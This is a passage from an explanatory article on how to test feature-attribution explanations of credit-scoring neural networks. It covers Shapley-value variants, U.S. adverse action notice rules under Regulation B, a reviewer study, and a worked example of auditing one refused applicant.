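| Deletion with a fixed filler | Queries that return a score | The one in use, on altered inputs |
| Retraining after removal (ROAR) | Training data and the training procedure | New networks |
| Training on masked inputs (Counterfactual Training) | The same | A new version, unless the bank deploys it |
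| Fine-tuned copy (F-Fidelity) | Weights and some data | A close copy |
| Separate evaluator (EVAL-X) | Labelled data, or many of the network's outputs | The evaluator |
| Marginal average | Queries and a sample of records | The one in use, on spliced records |
| Conditional average | Queries, and an estimate of which values occur together | The one in use, with errors from the estimate |
| Integrated gradients | Weights, or very many queries | The one in use, along the chosen path |
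| Feature visualisation, activation patching | Weights and internal states | The one in use, on inputs or in states that may never occur naturally |
| Resampling written reasoning | The reasoning, and a way to restart the model partway through it | The one in use |
| Trials on new kinds of input | Queries | The one in use, on those inputs |

An auditor limited to queries can estimate integrated gradients by slightly changing one feature at a time. With a path of 50 steps, this takes about 1,000 queries for a record with 20 columns and more than 7.5 million for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

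The auditor could also train an imitation on the network's outputs and examine the imitation's weights. But the findings would describe the imitation, which may work differently from the bank's network even if the two match on ordinary applications. The 270 bracket networks, for example, agreed on familiar strings but disagreed on new ones.

For tabular data, that leaves deletion tests, the two averages and trials on new inputs as the practical choices. All of them run the network in use, but they compare different inputs, and technical constraints alone don't determine which comparison is right.

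### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to make that choice explicit. They divide a faithfulness test into the comparisons it makes, the rule for judging each comparison, and the rule for combining the judgements:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the original input and $s$ is the network's score. Each comparison $\omega$, drawn from the distribution $\nu$, pairs $x$ with an altered input. The rule $\ell$ measures how well the network's scores fit the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. They rewrite eight published tests in this form, including these four.

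| Test | Comparisons | Rule for judging | Rule for combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | A larger fall in score is better | None needed for a single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | A smaller fall is better | None needed for a single comparison |
| Infidelity | Many random alterations | The predicted and actual changes should be close | Average |
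| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, replaced with baseline values | Pairs each fall in score with the set's total attribution | Correlation |

ROAR does not fit this scheme, which keeps the model fixed and varies only the input. A description of ROAR would also have to specify how to train the new models. Shanklin and colleagues exclude it for that reason and do not claim that it is a bad test.

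They argue that these tests give conflicting results mainly because an explanation can be interpreted in more than one way. A list of important words can mean that the verdict depended on those words, or that the words were enough to produce it. More careful measurement can't determine which interpretation to test, so a tester has to justify the choice from the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose.

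The dispute about unfamiliar inputs depends on whether the value that replaces a removed feature is part of the claim or only a detail of measurement. If it is only a detail, an unrealistic value causes error that better estimates can reduce. If it is part of the claim, using that value causes no error.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to adverse action notices, in which American lenders give their principal reasons for refusing credit. The notices come under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the regulation.

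The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give every principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see its relevance. If an application passes the automated scoring but a member of staff then refuses it, the reasons must come from the staff review. An auditor should therefore check that the network made the decision before testing any explanation of it.

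The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Under the interpretation, there is no fixed number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help.

It also allows various methods for selecting the reasons, and describes two. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other the average among all applicants.

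These methods suit a scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. On a scorecard, the applicant's points for a factor minus the average points equal that factor's marginal Shapley value. Both of the CFPB's examples are therefore marginal averages over different groups of people. The conditional average is a riskier basis for a notice because it can give importance to a column that the network ignores, and the reasons in a notice must relate only to factors that the system actually scored.

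A network does not give separate points for each factor, so lenders need another method. Shanklin and colleagues examine one that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The method groups related columns into factors and compares the applicant with a single approved profile. It then uses Shapley's formula to divide the difference in score among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

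The choice of profile matters, and Shanklin and colleagues find good support for using one that only just qualifies. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's examples uses applicants near the pass mark. Congress also intended the notices to help people see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo method permits a profile that only just qualifies, but its published illustration uses a much stronger one, with every feature at a favourable 75th percentile.

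The law gives less guidance on factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under Shapley's formula | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
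|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure were a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either named factor.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose instead that the penalty of 4 applies when either the history is short or credit use is heavy. An applicant with both problems gains nothing from correcting just one, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason not to rely on Shapley shares here, but that it does not determine what to use instead.

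With four factors, the Shapley calculation also runs the network on 14 records that combine values from the applicant and the approved profile. The official interpretation does not require these records to resemble those of real people. A lender could satisfy the interpretation's wording on accurate reasons and still base a notice on how the network responds to impossible records.

The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies to complex algorithms. It withdrew them in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty and the official interpretation remain in force.

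### Clear explanations and better decisions

Banks also show explanations to the staff who review a model's decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of Shapley variant matters to such reviewers. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a private set of card payments and four public datasets covering health risks in pregnancy, incomes and two kinds of credit.

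Each participant saw a risk score, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short sentences based on them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The participant decided whether the case was a risk, stated how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers kept the display the same and changed only the Shapley variant. They also showed some cases with no explanation for comparison.

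The table gives odds ratios for six of the eight variants. A ratio above 1 means that a clear rating, higher confidence or a correct decision became more likely, and a ratio of 1.5 raises a 50 per cent chance to 60 per cent. The clarity ratios are relative to the average explanation, and the confidence and accuracy ratios are relative to no explanation.

| Source of the missing values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
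|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Each column separately, ignoring all relationships | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal average | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Conditional average | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Altered records that reach another outcome | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Records whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants found explanations clearest when each column was drawn separately, even though this produces very unrealistic records. Using the conditional average raised their confidence the most. None of the accuracy figures differs reliably from 1. Filling in zeros made the typical decision about 16 per cent slower. Scores from standard tests, including a deletion test, did not predict clearer explanations or greater confidence.

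Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a good reason for concern, but it is indirect evidence. A direct test would compare how often people followed the model's wrong scores with and without an explanation. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the clearest variant, the plausible range runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit.

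Most participants were not professional analysts, and the models were logistic regressions and decision trees instead of neural networks. The explanations were fast estimates from a separately trained network. Its top-ranked feature matched that of the slower calculation only 63 per cent of the time for the conditional average, compared with 80 per cent for the marginal average. Some of the differences between variants may therefore come from estimation errors.

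Fraud systems must respond within milliseconds, so the researchers needed fast estimates and left out ManifoldShap. But under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, which is long enough to compute and compare both averages.

### One refusal, three questions

Suppose a bank's network treats familiar applications as a simple scorecard would. The scorecard gives 3 points to people who use little of their credit card limit and 2 points to people with no long gap in their employment, and it approves anyone with at least 2 points. The network also receives each applicant's sex but doesn't use it.

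In this invented example, half the applicants are women. Forty per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men have a gap in their records. Thirty per cent of applicants use most of their card limit, regardless of sex or employment. One woman uses most of her limit and has a gap, so she gets 0 points and the bank refuses her.

She asks why she was not approved. Kumar and colleagues draw on research showing that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen, in this case an approval. They add that the average output, the usual contrast in a Shapley explanation, may not match the output of any possible case. In this example the average is 3.6 points, but the only possible totals are 0, 2, 3 and 5. The table shows how far she falls short of three groups.

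| Comparison group | Shortfall on card use | Shortfall on employment |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Applicants with exactly 2 points | 0 | 2 |
| Applicants with 2 or 3 points | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The main reason depends on the comparison group, and the CFPB's examples would allow any of the three groups. Applicants with exactly 2 points all use most of their card limit, as she does, so comparing her with them leaves card use out of the notice. Yet lower card use would have earned her 3 points and an approval, and it is the only one of the two reasons that she can change. A reference group close to the pass mark is easy to defend in principle, but the notice can omit the most useful advice if that group includes only one kind of successful applicant. The bank should compare her with each kind of applicant who narrowly passes, and name both reasons.

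An auditor then asks whether the network uses sex, which would be illegal. To test for direct use, the auditor takes real applications, changes only the entry for sex and submits both versions, which receive the same points. The altered records are realistic because some men have employment gaps. If the form also recorded maternity leave, the same change could produce a record of a man who had taken it, and the score for that record would be poor evidence of how the bank treats real applicants.

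Kumar and colleagues also warn that a model can behave differently on spliced records than on real ones and so mislead an audit.

The auditor may also want to know whether another column acts as a proxy for sex, which requires real applications from women and men, with their usual differences left in. The network refuses 12 per cent of the women and 3 per cent of the men, because more of the women have gaps. The conditional average reflects this connection and gives the sex column −0.15 points in the refused woman's explanation, while the marginal average gives it 0. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in lending decisions.

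A rule of April 2026 changed which of these results matters in law. Regulation B still prohibits treating people differently because of their sex, which the paired records test for. But according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects test", under which unequal results could count as discrimination. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 21 July and that the parties to one lawsuit will file arguments until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced another suit, which civil rights and community groups filed in October. A careful auditor would report both results, since the courts may restore the effects test.

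Finally, the bank plans to lend to people who have just moved to the country, and its managers ask how the network will treat them. These applicants have no credit card, so the form records their card use as zero, and their foreign jobs appear as a long gap in employment. The scorecard gives them 3 points and predicts approval. But it only summarises how the network treats familiar records, and few people in the training data would have had both no card use and no recorded employment.

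The auditor should use the unfamiliar records themselves as comparison inputs. This means submitting applications from real newcomers, or realistic invented ones if the bank has none yet, and varying the income and other entries within the range that newcomers are likely to have. Gaps should not be filled with values from existing customers, because that would give the newcomers card histories they do not have. The trial will show whom the network approves, but the bank must lend to some of those people to find out whether they repay.
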